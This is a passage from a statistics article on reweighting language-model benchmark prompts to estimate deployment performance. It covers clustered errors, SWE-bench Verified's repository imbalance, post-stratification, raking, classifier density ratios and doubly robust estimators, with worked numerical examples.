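Kjorvezir and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring prompts are interchangeable. They found that neighbours tend to share a category and difficulty level, but that one cannot replace the other. Two prompts that an embedding model places close together may therefore still provide separate evidence about the model being tested.

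### Protection against copies and padding

The case for inverse-density weights is much stronger when the clusters consist of copies. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud (2025) considers an arbitrary collection of items, which an adversary may have chosen, and looks for weights the adversary cannot exploit. The central requirement is that similar items share weight, so that adding a clone of an item does not increase the influence of what it measures. The weights must also be symmetric, and they must be continuous so that a tiny change in an item's position cannot make them jump.

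Suppose a suite has five benchmarks, and model C beats model D by 8 points on one of them and loses by 3 points on each of the other four. C trails by 0.8 points on average. C's developer then publishes four near-copies of the favourable benchmark and persuades the suite's operators to include them. With equal weights, C now leads by 3.1 points. If the five similar benchmarks share one benchmark's weight, C trails by 0.8 points, as before.

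Copies are a problem under the q/p rule too, because they raise p without raising q. An evaluator who knew q would use the ratio, which corrects for the copies automatically. With no information about q, sharing weight among near-copies is a sensible precaution, especially for collections of benchmarks. The number of published benchmarks on a topic depends on what researchers find interesting and easy to test, so it is little evidence of what users need.

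Lin and Lin tested how well the precaution works on WildScores, their collection of developers' published results for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. Most developers report only a few benchmarks, so about 90% of possible scores are missing. Before averaging, they fit a curve to each benchmark to put easy and hard tests on a common scale of ability. For each of eight benchmarks in turn, they then added four exact copies and measured how many places the models moved in the overall ranking.

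When copies were added, models moved by an average of 1.95 places with equal weights on the common scale and 0.63 with density weights. Simple averaging of standardised scores did much worse, at 5.91 places. Density weights also helped when the copies had paraphrased descriptions, with an average movement of 0.96 places. The protection is incomplete, since one model moved 44 places after exact copies were added. These figures do not measure how far the density-weighted ranking lies from the equal-weighted one.

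Density weights can do worse than equal weights when scores are missing. If a benchmark and its four copies share one unit of weight, each gets a fifth, so a model with a score only on the original has a fifth of the intended weight on that skill, while a model with all five scores has the full weight. In tests where only a quarter of the models with a score on the original also had scores on the copies, density weights moved models by 0.76 places and equal weights by 0.68. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by computing the density separately for each model, over only the benchmarks its developer had reported.

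However, a ranking that resists copies is not necessarily more accurate. Lin and Lin also hid groups of related benchmarks and checked how well the overall ranking predicted the order of models on them. The average correlation was 0.802 with density weights and 0.799 with equal weights for their larger set of hidden benchmarks, and 0.839 and 0.840 for the smaller set. Neither difference was statistically distinguishable from zero. They also say they have not verified that the benchmarks with the lowest weights are redundant. The evidence supports using density weights to protect a ranking against duplication, but not to correct it towards any particular use.

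### Related prompts and the margin of error

Much of the concern about clustered prompts is about repetition, which makes a score less certain but does not change what it estimates. For example, a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions about it.

Clustered standard errors, which Miller used on DROP, account for this. The calculation takes four steps:

1. Subtract the average score from the score on each prompt.
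2. Add up the differences within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's sum and add the squares.
4. Take the square root and divide by the number of prompts.

When prompts within a cluster are unrelated, their positive and negative differences tend to cancel, so the result is close to the ordinary standard error. When the differences tend to have the same sign, their sum is large, and squaring makes it larger. Suppose a reading test has 20 passages with five questions each, and a model gets 70% right. If the questions are unrelated, the standard error is 4.6 points. If the model always gets all five questions on a passage right or all five wrong, the score is still 70%, but the standard error is 10.2 points, as if the test had only 20 questions.

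As a rule of thumb, if the scores in a cluster of m prompts have correlation r with one another, the variance of their average rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r. Even a tiny correlation can therefore matter in a big cluster. If the 231 Django tasks had a correlation of 0.02, the factor would be 5.6, and they would give about as much information as 41 unrelated tasks.

To compare two models, an evaluator applies the same four steps to the difference between their scores on each prompt. Difficulty that affects both models equally cancels out, so these differences are often less correlated than either model's scores. But if one model is particularly good with Django's code, the differences on Django tasks will rise together, and the comparison will be less certain than it looks.

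### Django and SWE-bench Verified

*SWE-ABS* (2026), a paper on strengthening the tests in SWE-bench Verified, reports how many of the benchmark's tasks come from each repository (a project's stored code and its history). Django has 231 of the 500 tasks, or 46%, followed by the algebra library sympy with 75 and the documentation tool Sphinx with 44. The plotting library seaborn has two, and the web framework Flask has one. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that the five largest repositories supply over 80% of the tasks. Kish's formula for weights, applied to these counts, shows that the tasks are spread no more widely than if they came from about four repositories of equal size.

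*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) deliberately uses the imbalance. Its test suite contains only Django tasks, on the reasoning that models with high SWE-bench Verified scores should do well on them if they do well anywhere.

Whether 46% Django is too much depends on whose work the score is meant to describe. A company that maintains Django sites might want more, and one that writes scientific software would want far less. Giving each repository equal weight would suit neither, and it would make the score very noisy, because the three tasks from Flask and seaborn would then determine a sixth of it. The effective sample size would fall from 500 to about 73.

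Reweighting repositories also cannot fix a larger gap in coverage. Brand and Denain point out that most software engineers work on private code that models were not trained on, while all 12 repositories are popular public projects that were probably in the training data. Private code has no chance of entering SWE-bench Verified, so positivity fails and no set of repository weights can make the benchmark represent it.

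*SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how the concentration affects the margin of error, which is a separate question. The paper is mainly about the winner's curse, the tendency of the top score on a noisy leaderboard to overstate the winner's ability because luck helped put that model on top. To measure it, Xu and colleagues repeatedly resample a benchmark's tasks at random, rank the models again each time, and record how often each model finishes in each place. They applied this method to 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified as of February 2026. Two entries using Claude 4.5 Opus were tied for first at 79.2%, and one using Doubao-Seed-Code was third at 78.8%, two tasks behind.

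Xu and colleagues compared three ways of resampling. The first draws tasks from the whole pool. The second draws them separately within each repository, which keeps the mix of repositories nearly fixed. The third gives each repository a random multiplier, the same for all models, that raises or lowers its influence. The table shows how often each of the top three entries came first, and the size of the leading tier, a group of models whose plausible ranges of positions all share at least one position.

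| Resampling | Tied leader 1 | Tied leader 2 | Third entry | Models in leading tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the whole pool | 30.5% | 29.0% | 26.4% | 13 |
| Tasks within each repository | 29.0% | 29.4% | 26.2% | 12 |
| Whole repositories | 30.6% | 29.1% | 33.8% | 4 |

None of the three gives any entry much more than a one-in-three chance of first place. When whole repositories move together, the third-ranked entry comes first more often than either of the two leaders. This may be because the leaders use the same underlying model and do well in the same repositories, so they split the draws that favour them.

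The tier sizes of 13 and 4 models are not comparable, so the drop does not show that allowing for clusters makes the ranking more certain, and theory suggests the opposite. Each draw from the whole pool used 268 tasks, while the repository method kept the noise level of all 500, and rankings shuffle more with fewer tasks. Twelve repositories are also too few for the method to be reliable, especially when a single multiplier affects nearly half the tasks. The repository results, which Xu and colleagues describe as a stress test, are best read as leaving the order at the top unsettled.

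Clustering had the expected effect on another benchmark in the same study, the telecom part of Tau2-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. Its tasks cover only three types of issue. When tasks of the same type moved together, the leader's chance of ranking first fell from 94.3% to 75.5%.

Which method to use depends on the target population. Resampling within repositories is the right choice for someone who cares about these 12 repositories in these proportions. Someone who hopes the result will carry over to other projects should instead treat the repositories as a random sample, and accept that it contains only 12. Neither method corrects the share of Django tasks, because both are centred on the benchmark's own mix.

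### When one method changes both

Some corrections for related prompts also change the target, and this is not always stated. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2025; ICML workshop, 2026) combines embeddings with a Bayesian hierarchical model. The method groups prompts by similarity and assumes that all prompts in a group have the same probability of success. Since nobody knows the right number of groups, it tries many numbers and gives more weight to those that fit the results better. It then averages the groups' success probabilities, weighting each group equally.

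They tried it on two small models from 2024 or earlier, Pythia-2.8B and Mamba-2.8B, using four sets of attack prompts from Garak, a tool for testing the security of language models. They concluded that treating every prompt as independent overstates the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. The grouped model also reduced the average error in predicting held-out results by 4–73%.

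Better predictions support the claim that similar prompts have similar success rates, but not the final step's equal weighting, which counts a group of 30 prompts the same as a group of one. On prompts meant to make a model output control codes for a computer terminal, the plain success rate was 31% for Mamba and 21% for Pythia. With groups from one embedding method, the rates were 26% and 24%. With groups that people had labelled, they were 20% and 23%, which put Pythia ahead.

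Llewellyn and colleagues present such shifts as corrections of bias. They are right if every type of attack is equally common in the setting of interest. If real attackers favour the types in the large groups, the plain average is more accurate. An evaluator who only wants accurate margins of error can keep the plain average and use clustered standard errors.

For Mamba on the terminal prompts, the 95% interval ran from 22% to 40% by the ordinary method and from 24% to 28% by the hierarchical model. The second interval is narrower, even though the hierarchical model found fewer independent samples, because that interval describes the average over the groups already in the benchmark, each of which the researchers had tested many times. It doesn't include the uncertainty about what other types of attack would have shown.

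METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, separates the two issues more clearly. Its main measure is the time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The estimate comes from about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, with 1 to 20 tasks in each (METR, 2026). METR down-weights large families by giving each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four tasks that are each alone in their family. It would count as 16 if all tasks had equal weight, and as one if all families did.

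Precision is a reason for such a compromise that does not depend on the target. If family size is unrelated to how well models do, down-weighting large families does not shift the estimate and can make it more precise, because the sixteenth task in a family adds less information than the first. The most precise total weight for a family of m tasks with correlation r is m ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). For 16 tasks and a correlation of 0.2, this is 4, the same total weight that METR's square-root rule gives. If large families are unusually easy or hard for their length, though, the weights also shift the target.

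METR estimates the margin of error separately, by resampling task families, then tasks within them, then individual attempts. The resulting intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. By comparison, dropping the family weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests a somewhat larger effect. It used a simpler method without these weights, got horizons usually within 25% of the originals, and attributed most of the difference to the weights. The two methods also differed in other ways, so the 10% figure better isolates the effect of the weights.

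All of this describes METR's method in March 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a newer round of evaluations that November. In the March analysis, the selection of tasks mattered far more than their weights. Leaving out the 34 public tasks, about 15% of the suite, cut the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leading model, from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, five tasks on which the model did especially well.

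## How can prompts be weighted when their probabilities are unknown?

When nobody recorded how prompts entered a benchmark, an analyst has to use a statistical model in place of the missing probabilities. Survey statisticians face the same task with web panels whose members volunteer. *Inference for Nonprobability Samples* (Elliott and Valliant, 2017) describes two approaches. In quasi-randomization, the analyst models each prompt's chance of selection and weights the prompt by the inverse of the estimate. In superpopulation modelling, the analyst models the scores instead and predicts them for requests outside the sample.

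Both approaches need information about deployment that the benchmark cannot supply. This may be the share of each kind of request, or a random sample from the request log with the same features recorded as for the benchmark prompts. Nobody has to run or grade a model on the logged requests. Chen, Li and Wu (2018), in *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples*, list three conditions for this to work:

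1. Selection is ignorable, so among prompts with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the score.
2. Positivity holds, so every request has some chance of selection.
3. Given the features, the selection of one prompt does not affect the selection of another.

Benchmarks that take several prompts from the same passage or repository violate the third condition, which mainly affects the margin of error. The first two conditions determine whether the weighted score estimates the right value.

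### Post-stratification

The simplest method needs only each stratum's share of deployment. For stratum h, let Pₕ be its share of the benchmark, Qₕ its share of deployment, and ȳₕ the model's mean score on its prompts. The post-stratified score is

sum of Qₕ × ȳₕ over all strata.

This is the same as weighting each prompt in the stratum by Qₕ/Pₕ, the density ratio q/p with the stratum as the only feature. The deployment shares can come from a request log or, for a population of people, from a census, as on the HUMAINE leaderboard.

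Suppose a benchmark is mostly coding, while users mostly want help with writing and answers to factual questions.

| Stratum | Benchmark share | Deployment share | Weight | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 60% | 20% | 1/3 | 80 | 70 |
| Writing | 20% | 40% | 2 | 60 | 66 |
| Factual questions | 20% | 40% | 2 | 70 | 72 |
| Plain average | | | | 74.0 | 69.6 |
| Post-stratified average | | | | 68.0 | 69.2 |

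Model A's post-stratified score is 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 60 + 0.4 × 70, or 68.0. Its lead of 4.4 points becomes a deficit of 1.2 because its advantage is in coding, which now has a third of its earlier weight.

If the benchmark has 1,000 prompts, Kish's effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ (600 × 1/9 + 400 × 4), or 600. The 600 coding prompts now have a fifth of the total weight, and the other 400 have the rest.

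Suppose the scores are percentages of correct answers. The standard error of B's 1.2-point lead is 2.7 points if the two models' successes within each stratum are unrelated, and 0.8 points if they overlap as much as these scores allow. Even with the smaller error, the data do not establish that B is better in deployment. They do show that A's advantage on the benchmark does not carry over, because weighting moves the gap by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 1.7 points if successes are unrelated.

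Uncertainty about the deployment shares matters much less here. Estimating them from 500 random requests in the log would contribute a standard error of only about 0.3 points to the gap.

### When a stratum hides a difference

Post-stratification assumes that the benchmark prompts in each stratum are interchangeable with users' requests in that stratum. This assumption would fail if, for example, the benchmark's coding prompts were harder than the coding requests users send.

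| Coding | Share of benchmark's coding prompts | Share of users' coding requests | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 75% | 25% | 76 | 62 |
| Easy | 25% | 75% | 92 | 94 |
| Average on the benchmark | | | 80 | 70 |
| Average for users | | | 88 | 86 |

The benchmark averages are still 80 and 70, so post-stratification still gives 68.0 and 69.2. On the users' real requests, the models would score 69.6 and 72.4. B's true lead is therefore 2.8 points, but post-stratification puts it at 1.2, even though the share of every stratum is correct.

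For each model, the remaining error is the sum over strata of

Qₕ × (mean score on the benchmark's prompts − mean score on users' requests).

The error is −1.6 points for A and −3.2 for B. Equal errors would cancel when one score is subtracted from the other, but these differ because the models' scores are much further apart on difficult coding prompts than on easy ones. With other scores, the error could favour B. If A's lead on users' coding requests were above 16 points, A would be ahead in deployment despite trailing in the post-stratified average.

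Opinion polls failed in this way before the 2015 British election. Pollsters set quotas and weights using age, sex, region, social grade and working status, but still got the result wrong. Elliott and Valliant describe an inquiry that considered eight explanations and blamed unrepresentative samples, which the weighting had not corrected. Poll respondents evidently voted differently from other people with the same demographic profile.

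There is similar evidence for prompts. Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, had language models rewrite benchmark prompts in the voices of 1,200 invented people while keeping the content. On DS-1000, a set of data-science coding tasks, Qwen-3-32b solved 18% of the tasks in the writing styles where it did best and 12% in those where it did worst. An analyst who puts all these prompts in one coding stratum would miss this difference. The styles come from language models imitating people, so the size of the effect for real users is uncertain.

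The same study used post-stratification for a different problem, the possible over-representation of easy questions after a checking model discarded rewrites that had lost information needed for the answer. Truong and colleagues averaged each original prompt's score over the ten models under test, used a clustering algorithm to sort the prompts into ten difficulty strata, and weighted the remaining rewrites to match the original mix of difficulty.

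They could do this because they had scored every original prompt, so they knew how common each difficulty level was. The target was the original benchmark, not any deployment distribution. An analyst who wanted to match the difficulty of users' requests would first have to estimate that difficulty, by scoring some requests or predicting it from their text.

The order of the ten models changed little under the rewrites. But Truong and colleagues chose models of very different ability, which makes reversals less likely. In a simulation based on the public DS-1000 leaderboard, the mix of writing styles could move a model down 19 places or up 14, assuming every other model's score stayed the same.

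### What finer strata cost

The obvious remedy for a hidden difference is to split the stratum. In the coding example, the hard prompts are 45% of the benchmark and 5% of deployment, so they get a weight of 1/9. The easy prompts are 15% of both, so they get a weight of 1. Splitting the stratum removes the bias and reduces the effective sample size only from 600 to 570.

Crossing more features leaves fewer prompts in each cell, on average. Three tasks, five languages and four length bands make 60 cells, or about 17 prompts per cell in a benchmark of 1,000. Some cells will have far fewer. A cell expected to contain two prompts in a random draw of 1,000 will be empty about one time in seven. An empty cell has no mean score, so the analyst has to merge it with another cell or predict its score. If a cell has only one prompt but accounts for 2% of deployment, that prompt gets a weight of 20.

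Weighting on a feature reduces bias only if the feature is related to both which prompts were included and how models score on them. If a benchmark has too few prompts ending in a question mark, but models do equally well with and without one, weighting to correct the share of such prompts adds noise without reducing bias. For comparing models, the useful features are those for which the gap between the models' scores varies.

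### Raking to several margins

An analyst may know how common each task and each language is, but not how common each combination is. Raking adjusts the weights to match the task shares, then the language shares, and repeats until both match.

Suppose that 90% of the example's coding prompts and 80% of its writing and factual prompts are in English. Overall, 86% of the benchmark is in English, compared with 60% of deployment. Raking starts by multiplying the weights of coding prompts by 1/3 and the rest by 2, so that each task's share matches deployment. English prompts then have 82% of the total weight. Raking next multiplies the weights of English prompts by 60/82 and the others by 40/18, which makes the language shares match deployment but moves the task shares slightly away from it. The table shows the number of prompts in each cell and their total weight after each step.

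| Cell | Prompts | After matching tasks | After matching languages | After repeating until both match | Final weight per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, English | 540 | 180 | 132 | 149 | 0.28 |
| Coding, other | 60 | 20 | 44 | 51 | 0.85 |
| Writing, English | 160 | 320 | 234 | 226 | 1.41 |
| Writing, other | 40 | 80 | 178 | 174 | 4.36 |
| Factual, English | 160 | 320 | 234 | 226 | 1.41 |
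| Factual, other | 40 | 80 | 178 | 174 | 4.36 |

Each prompt's final weight is a task factor multiplied by a language factor. Within every task, a non-English prompt weighs 3.1 times as much as an English one. Matching the languages reduces the effective sample size from 600 to about 446.

Raking matches the margins to their targets but keeps the benchmark's own association between task and language. In the weighted data, 26% of coding is in other languages, compared with 44% of writing. If 40% of users' requests were in other languages for every task, the weighted data would have the right margins but would underrepresent other languages in coding and overrepresent them in writing.

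That error does not always matter. The raked score is correct if the true density ratio is a task factor times a language factor. It is also correct if the model's mean score is a task effect plus a language effect, because the average then depends only on the margins. Raking fails when neither condition holds, for example when the association between task and language differs between benchmark and deployment and a model is unusually weak at one combination, such as writing in other languages.

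### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

When cells are small, their mean scores are unreliable. Multilevel regression with post-stratification estimates them by borrowing information from similar cells. Researchers used it to forecast the 2012 US presidential election from a poll of Xbox players, who were far from a cross-section of voters. For a benchmark, it works as follows:

1. Fit a regression that predicts scores from features such as task, language and length, with an extra adjustment for each cell.
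2. Estimate each cell's mean by combining its own prompts with the regression's prediction.
3. Average the estimates, weighting each cell by its share of deployment.

In the basic version, the estimate for a cell with n prompts is

k × (the cell's own mean) + (1 − k) × (the regression's prediction), where k = n ÷ (n + σ²/τ²).

Here σ² is the variance of scores within a cell, and τ² is the variance of the true cell means around the regression's predictions. The estimate for a cell stays close to the cell's own mean when it has many prompts and moves towards the prediction when it has few.

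Suppose a cell has four prompts about writing in another language, with a mean score of 25%, and the regression predicts 58%. With σ² = 0.24 and τ² = 0.01, the weight k on the cell's own mean is 4 ÷ 28, or one seventh, so the estimate is about 53%. With 200 prompts, that weight would be 89%, and with none, the estimate would be the regression's prediction.

This reduces the noise of fine strata, but the regression determines the result wherever data are scarce. If models are much worse at writing in other languages than the regression predicts, four prompts will do little to correct the estimate. The analyst also needs the deployment share of every cell, whereas raking needs only the margins, but a random sample of logged requests provides both.

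To compare two models, an analyst can fit the regression to the difference between their scores on each prompt. The adjustments then show where the gap is unusual, which could be harder to see with two separate regressions.

### Estimating the density ratio with a classifier

Cells become impractical when the features are continuous or numerous, as with a text embedding of several hundred numbers. A classifier can estimate the density ratio without cells. The analyst trains it on a mixture of benchmark prompts and logged requests to predict which set each one came from. Let c(x) be the estimated probability that a prompt with features x came from the log. By Bayes' rule,

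q(x)/p(x) = (number of benchmark prompts ÷ number of logged requests) × c(x) ÷ (1 − c(x)),

where both numbers are counts in the training data. With equal numbers from each source in the three-stratum example, a quarter of the coding prompts come from the log, and so do two thirds of the writing prompts. The odds c ÷ (1 − c) are 1/3 and 2, the same as the post-stratification weights.

A common mistake is to skip the conversion to odds and treat the classifier's output as an inclusion probability. Chen and colleagues show that several earlier survey methods did this and produced biased estimates. In the example, the probability of coming from the benchmark is 3/4 for a coding prompt and 1/3 for the others. Weighting by the inverses, 4/3 and 3, gives coding 40% of the total weight instead of 20%. Model A would then score 71.0 and model B 69.4, putting A back in the lead.

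Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by modelling the inclusion probability π(x) itself. They would ideally fit the model to the features of every unit in the population. As these are unavailable, they use a random reference sample, in which each unit has a known design weight d. With logistic regression, the fitted probabilities satisfy

sum of x over the benchmark = sum of d × π(x) × x over the reference sample.

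The model has to reproduce the benchmark's feature totals. If the log holds 100,000 requests, the benchmark contains 600 of the 20,000 coding requests and 200 of the 40,000 writing requests, so their probabilities of inclusion are 3% and 0.5%. The inverse weights, about 33 and 200, are in the same 1:6 ratio as 1/3 and 2.

Both approaches need accurate probability estimates, and producing these is harder than putting most prompts in the right set. With equal numbers of training prompts from each set, c = 0.99 gives a weight of 99 and c = 0.995 gives a weight of 199. An error of half a percentage point here roughly doubles the prompt's influence but would hardly affect the classifier's accuracy.

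### Why a very good classifier is bad news

Near-perfect separation between benchmark prompts and users' requests is a problem, although developers usually want a classifier to separate two groups well. It means that the benchmark contains hardly anything resembling those requests, so most of its prompts get weights close to zero and a few get very large ones.

The usual measure of separation is the area under the curve, or AUC. In this case it is the probability that the classifier gives a random logged request a higher value of c than a random benchmark prompt. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. For a large benchmark, the effective sample size as a share of the prompts is about

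1 ÷ (average of (q/p)² over the benchmark distribution).

As an illustration, suppose that one feature follows a bell curve of the same width in both sets, with different means.

| Distance between means, in standard deviations | AUC | Effective share of the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 78% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 37% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.01% |

At an AUC of 0.92, 1,000 prompts have an effective sample size of about 18. At 0.98, it is less than one, so the prompts needed to represent deployment are probably missing altogether. The observed weights would overstate the effective sample size, because the prompts that should have the largest weights are missing.

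Shi, Liu and Zhou (2026), in *Inferential Evaluation of Surrogate-Derived Models under Covariate Shift*, provide these diagnostics for real preference data. They used comparisons from 2023 in which people chose between two models' answers on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They wanted to estimate how well a score trained on AI judges' verdicts would predict people's choices in a later period, 26 May to 26 June, which they treated as deployment. They reweighted two earlier sets of comparisons to resemble the deployment data.

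| | Comparisons from 24 April to 7 May | Comparisons from 7 to 26 May |
|---|---|---|
| Number of comparisons | 2,816 | 3,590 |
| AUC of the classifier against the later period | 0.802 | 0.628 |
| Effective sample size | 428 (15%) | 2,357 (66%) |
| Largest weight | 55.1 | 7.4 |

The set from late April and early May lost 85% of its effective size, although it was only weeks older than the target. Much of the shift came from changes in which models were on the site. The features included the models' answers as well as the prompts, so a comparison of prompts alone might have shown more overlap.

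To get even this much overlap, Shi and colleagues narrowed the target to comparisons between model families present in all the periods, leaving about half of the later comparisons (1,499 of 3,027). Narrowing the target is a legitimate response to poor overlap if the evaluator reports it, because the result no longer describes the excluded comparisons.

A high AUC can also come from superficial features. For example, if benchmark questions all end with four lettered options, a classifier could use that to identify nearly every one. Removing such features from the classifier restores the measured overlap. This is justified if the features do not affect the gap between models, but the results for persona rewrites are a reason to check this before removing features that seem purely stylistic. A low AUC does not prove that overlap is good, because a weak classifier may have missed a real difference.

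*Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative to simple trimming for limiting extreme weights. The method first estimates the relative density ratio, q ÷ (αq + (1 − α)p), where α is a number between 0 and 1. This ratio never exceeds 1/α, which makes it easier to estimate than q/p. The method then caps the estimate and converts it back to an ordinary density ratio.

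In *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026) study weights of the form (q/p)^λ, where λ ranges from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction). They average the prediction models fitted with different values of λ because the best value depends on facts the analyst does not know.

Both papers are about training predictors, but softening the weights has the same effect on a benchmark score. With λ = 0.5 in the three-stratum example, the effective sample size rises from 600 to 832. Coding then has 38% of the weight instead of 20%, and A is ahead again, by 70.7 to 69.4. Softening gains this precision by estimating the score for a mix of requests that differs from the one users send.

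### Doubly robust estimators

Weighting depends on a model of selection, and regression depends on a model of the scores. A doubly robust estimator uses both. For each AI model under evaluation, the analyst fits a regression m(x) that predicts its score from a prompt's features, then computes

(average of m(x) over the logged requests) + (weighted average of y − m(x) over the benchmark prompts).

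The benchmark prompts get density-ratio weights. *Pseudo Empirical Likelihood Inference for Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2025) states that if either the selection model or the score model is correctly specified, the estimator is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the samples grow.

The three-stratum example shows why. Model A's correct score is 68. The table combines right and wrong predictions with right and wrong weights.

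| Predicted scores for coding, writing and factual questions | Weights | Average prediction | Correction | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 60, 70 (right) | 1, 1, 1 (wrong) | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| 75, 75, 75 (wrong) | 1/3, 2, 2 (right) | 75 | −7 | 68 |
| 75, 75, 75 (wrong) | 1, 1, 1 (wrong) | 75 | −1 | 74 |

With right predictions there is no average error to correct, so the weights do not matter. With right weights, the correction removes whatever error the predictions contain. Shi and colleagues give the general formula, in which the estimator's error is the benchmark average of

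(true density ratio − weight used) × (predicted score − true mean score).

Because the two errors multiply, the result can be accurate even when both models are slightly wrong. Suppose the analyst predicts 63 for writing instead of 60 and uses weights of 0.5, 1.75 and 1.75. Predictions alone would miss the correct score by 1.2 points and weights alone would miss it by 1.5, but the combined estimate would miss it by only 0.15.

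The formula has the same form as the one used in active statistical inference, but its guarantee is weaker because the probabilities are estimated rather than recorded. A poor prediction rule is therefore harmless only if the selection model is right.

Shi and colleagues tested a more elaborate estimator of this type on the Arena data. They again measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For the later period, the estimated AUC was 0.796 using predictions alone, 0.841 using weights alone, and 0.848 using the full method (95% interval 0.814 to 0.881). They then revealed people's actual choices, on which the fitted score had an AUC of 0.810.

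The full method estimates how well a score would perform with unlimited training labels from the AI judges, while 0.810 describes the score fitted to the available labels. The comparison therefore cannot show which method was most accurate, but it gives no evidence that weighting made the estimate more accurate.

A second test, on census records of Californians' incomes, supports the method more clearly. The team sampled people with probabilities that depended only on age, so selection was ignorable. The overlap was also good, with effective sample sizes of 333 out of 447 and 438 out of 552. Predictions alone gave an AUC of 0.707, and the full method gave 0.866, close to the 0.855 the team found after revealing the incomes.

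The margins of error depend heavily on the quality of the fitted models. In one of the paper's simulations, where the fitted models had the correct form, the 95% intervals contained the true value 93–96% of the time. With gradient boosting, a flexible machine-learning method, they did so only 29–92% of the time, depending on the quantity being estimated. Flexible models therefore did not produce trustworthy intervals with samples of this size, even though they are attractive when the correct form is unknown.

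### A deployment-weighted score with few graded answers

Grading can be a further difficulty, since people may have graded only some of a model's answers. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, introduce LACE, a method that supplements a small number of reliable grades with cheap signals such as an AI judge's rating of every answer. One version gives a deployment-weighted score. With a single signal, it is

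The adjusted mean grade is (weighted mean of the grades) − b × (weighted mean of the signal on graded answers − weighted mean of the signal on all answers).

All three means use density-ratio weights. If the graded answers have better ratings than the rest, their grades are probably also too favourable, so the formula lowers the score. The coefficient b sets the size of this correction and is chosen to minimise the noise.

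Zhang and colleagues derived this score but did not test it, and they describe it as a theoretical extension. Their proof requires the density ratio to be known and bounded. Their experiments instead estimated a model's accuracy at each level of a feature such as difficulty. Across eight benchmarks and three models, LACE reduced the mean squared error of these estimates by a factor of about 5.5 compared with using the grades alone.

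LACE therefore helps when grades are scarce, but it doesn't help with unknown weights. According to the paper's variance formula, the gain in precision disappears once people have graded every answer. If all 1,000 answers in the three-stratum example had grades, LACE could not recover any of the precision lost to weighting.

### What none of the methods can correct

All these estimators use the same recorded features, so a difference that the features miss affects them all. When the benchmark's coding prompts are harder than users' coding prompts and nobody has recorded difficulty, a regression fitted to the benchmark predicts 80 for model A on coding, and the coding weight is 1/3. Post-stratification and the doubly robust estimator both give 68.0, while the true figure is 69.6, because the selection model and the score model both omit difficulty.

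An evaluator could detect the problem by grading the model on some of the users' own requests. On 100 random coding requests from the log, model A should get about 88% right, compared with 80% on the benchmark. That 8-point difference, with a standard error of about 3.6 points, would be large enough to cast doubt on the assumption that the two sets of coding prompts are interchangeable. The 100 requests would also have known inclusion probabilities, so the evaluator could use them to estimate the coding score directly.

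## When can reweighting change which of two models is ahead?

A short calculation shows how large an error in the weights must be to change the order of the models.

### The covariance condition

For each prompt, let d be model A's score minus model B's, and let w be the prompt's weight. If answers are simply right or wrong, d is 1 when only A succeeds, −1 when only B succeeds, and 0 otherwise. The plain gap is the mean of d, and the weighted gap is

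(mean of w × d) ÷ (mean of w).

By the definition of covariance, the mean of w × d equals (mean of w) × (mean of d) + Cov(w, d). Dividing by the mean of w gives

weighted gap = plain gap + Cov(w, d) ÷ (mean of w).

The order changes only if the second term has the opposite sign to the plain gap and a larger absolute value. In the three-stratum example, the plain gap was 4.4 points and the second term was −5.6, which put B ahead by 1.2 points.

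Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, used the same algebra to describe the error of a survey average, with an indicator of whether each person responded in place of w. The identity is exact and needs no assumptions about how anyone chose the sample. Following Meng, one can split the second term into three factors:

(correlation of w and d) × (standard deviation of w ÷ mean of w) × (standard deviation of d).

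The correlation measures how strongly the heavily weighted prompts favour one model. The middle factor measures how uneven the weights are, and the last factor depends mostly on how often the models' results differ. A reversal can therefore happen only if the models have different strengths, and it happens most easily when the unweighted gap is small or the weights are very uneven.

Reweighting can change both models' scores a lot without changing the gap between them. Suppose A succeeds on 90% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones, and B is 3 points lower on each. Cutting the share of hard prompts from a half to a tenth raises A's score from 70% to 86% and B's from 67% to 83%. The weights are strongly related to each model's score, but the gap stays at 3 points because they are unrelated to the difference between the two scores. The weather-forecasting study came close to this case, and reweighting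 changed the leader on only one measure.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, model A is ahead if the prompts that only A gets right have more total weight than the prompts that only B gets right. Prompts that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect the size of the weighted gap but not which model is ahead.

### When one model leads in every stratum

If A leads in every stratum, no choice of stratum weights can put B ahead. The weighted gap is an average of the stratum gaps, so it can't fall below the smallest of them. If B leads in at least one stratum, putting enough weight on that stratum will put B ahead.

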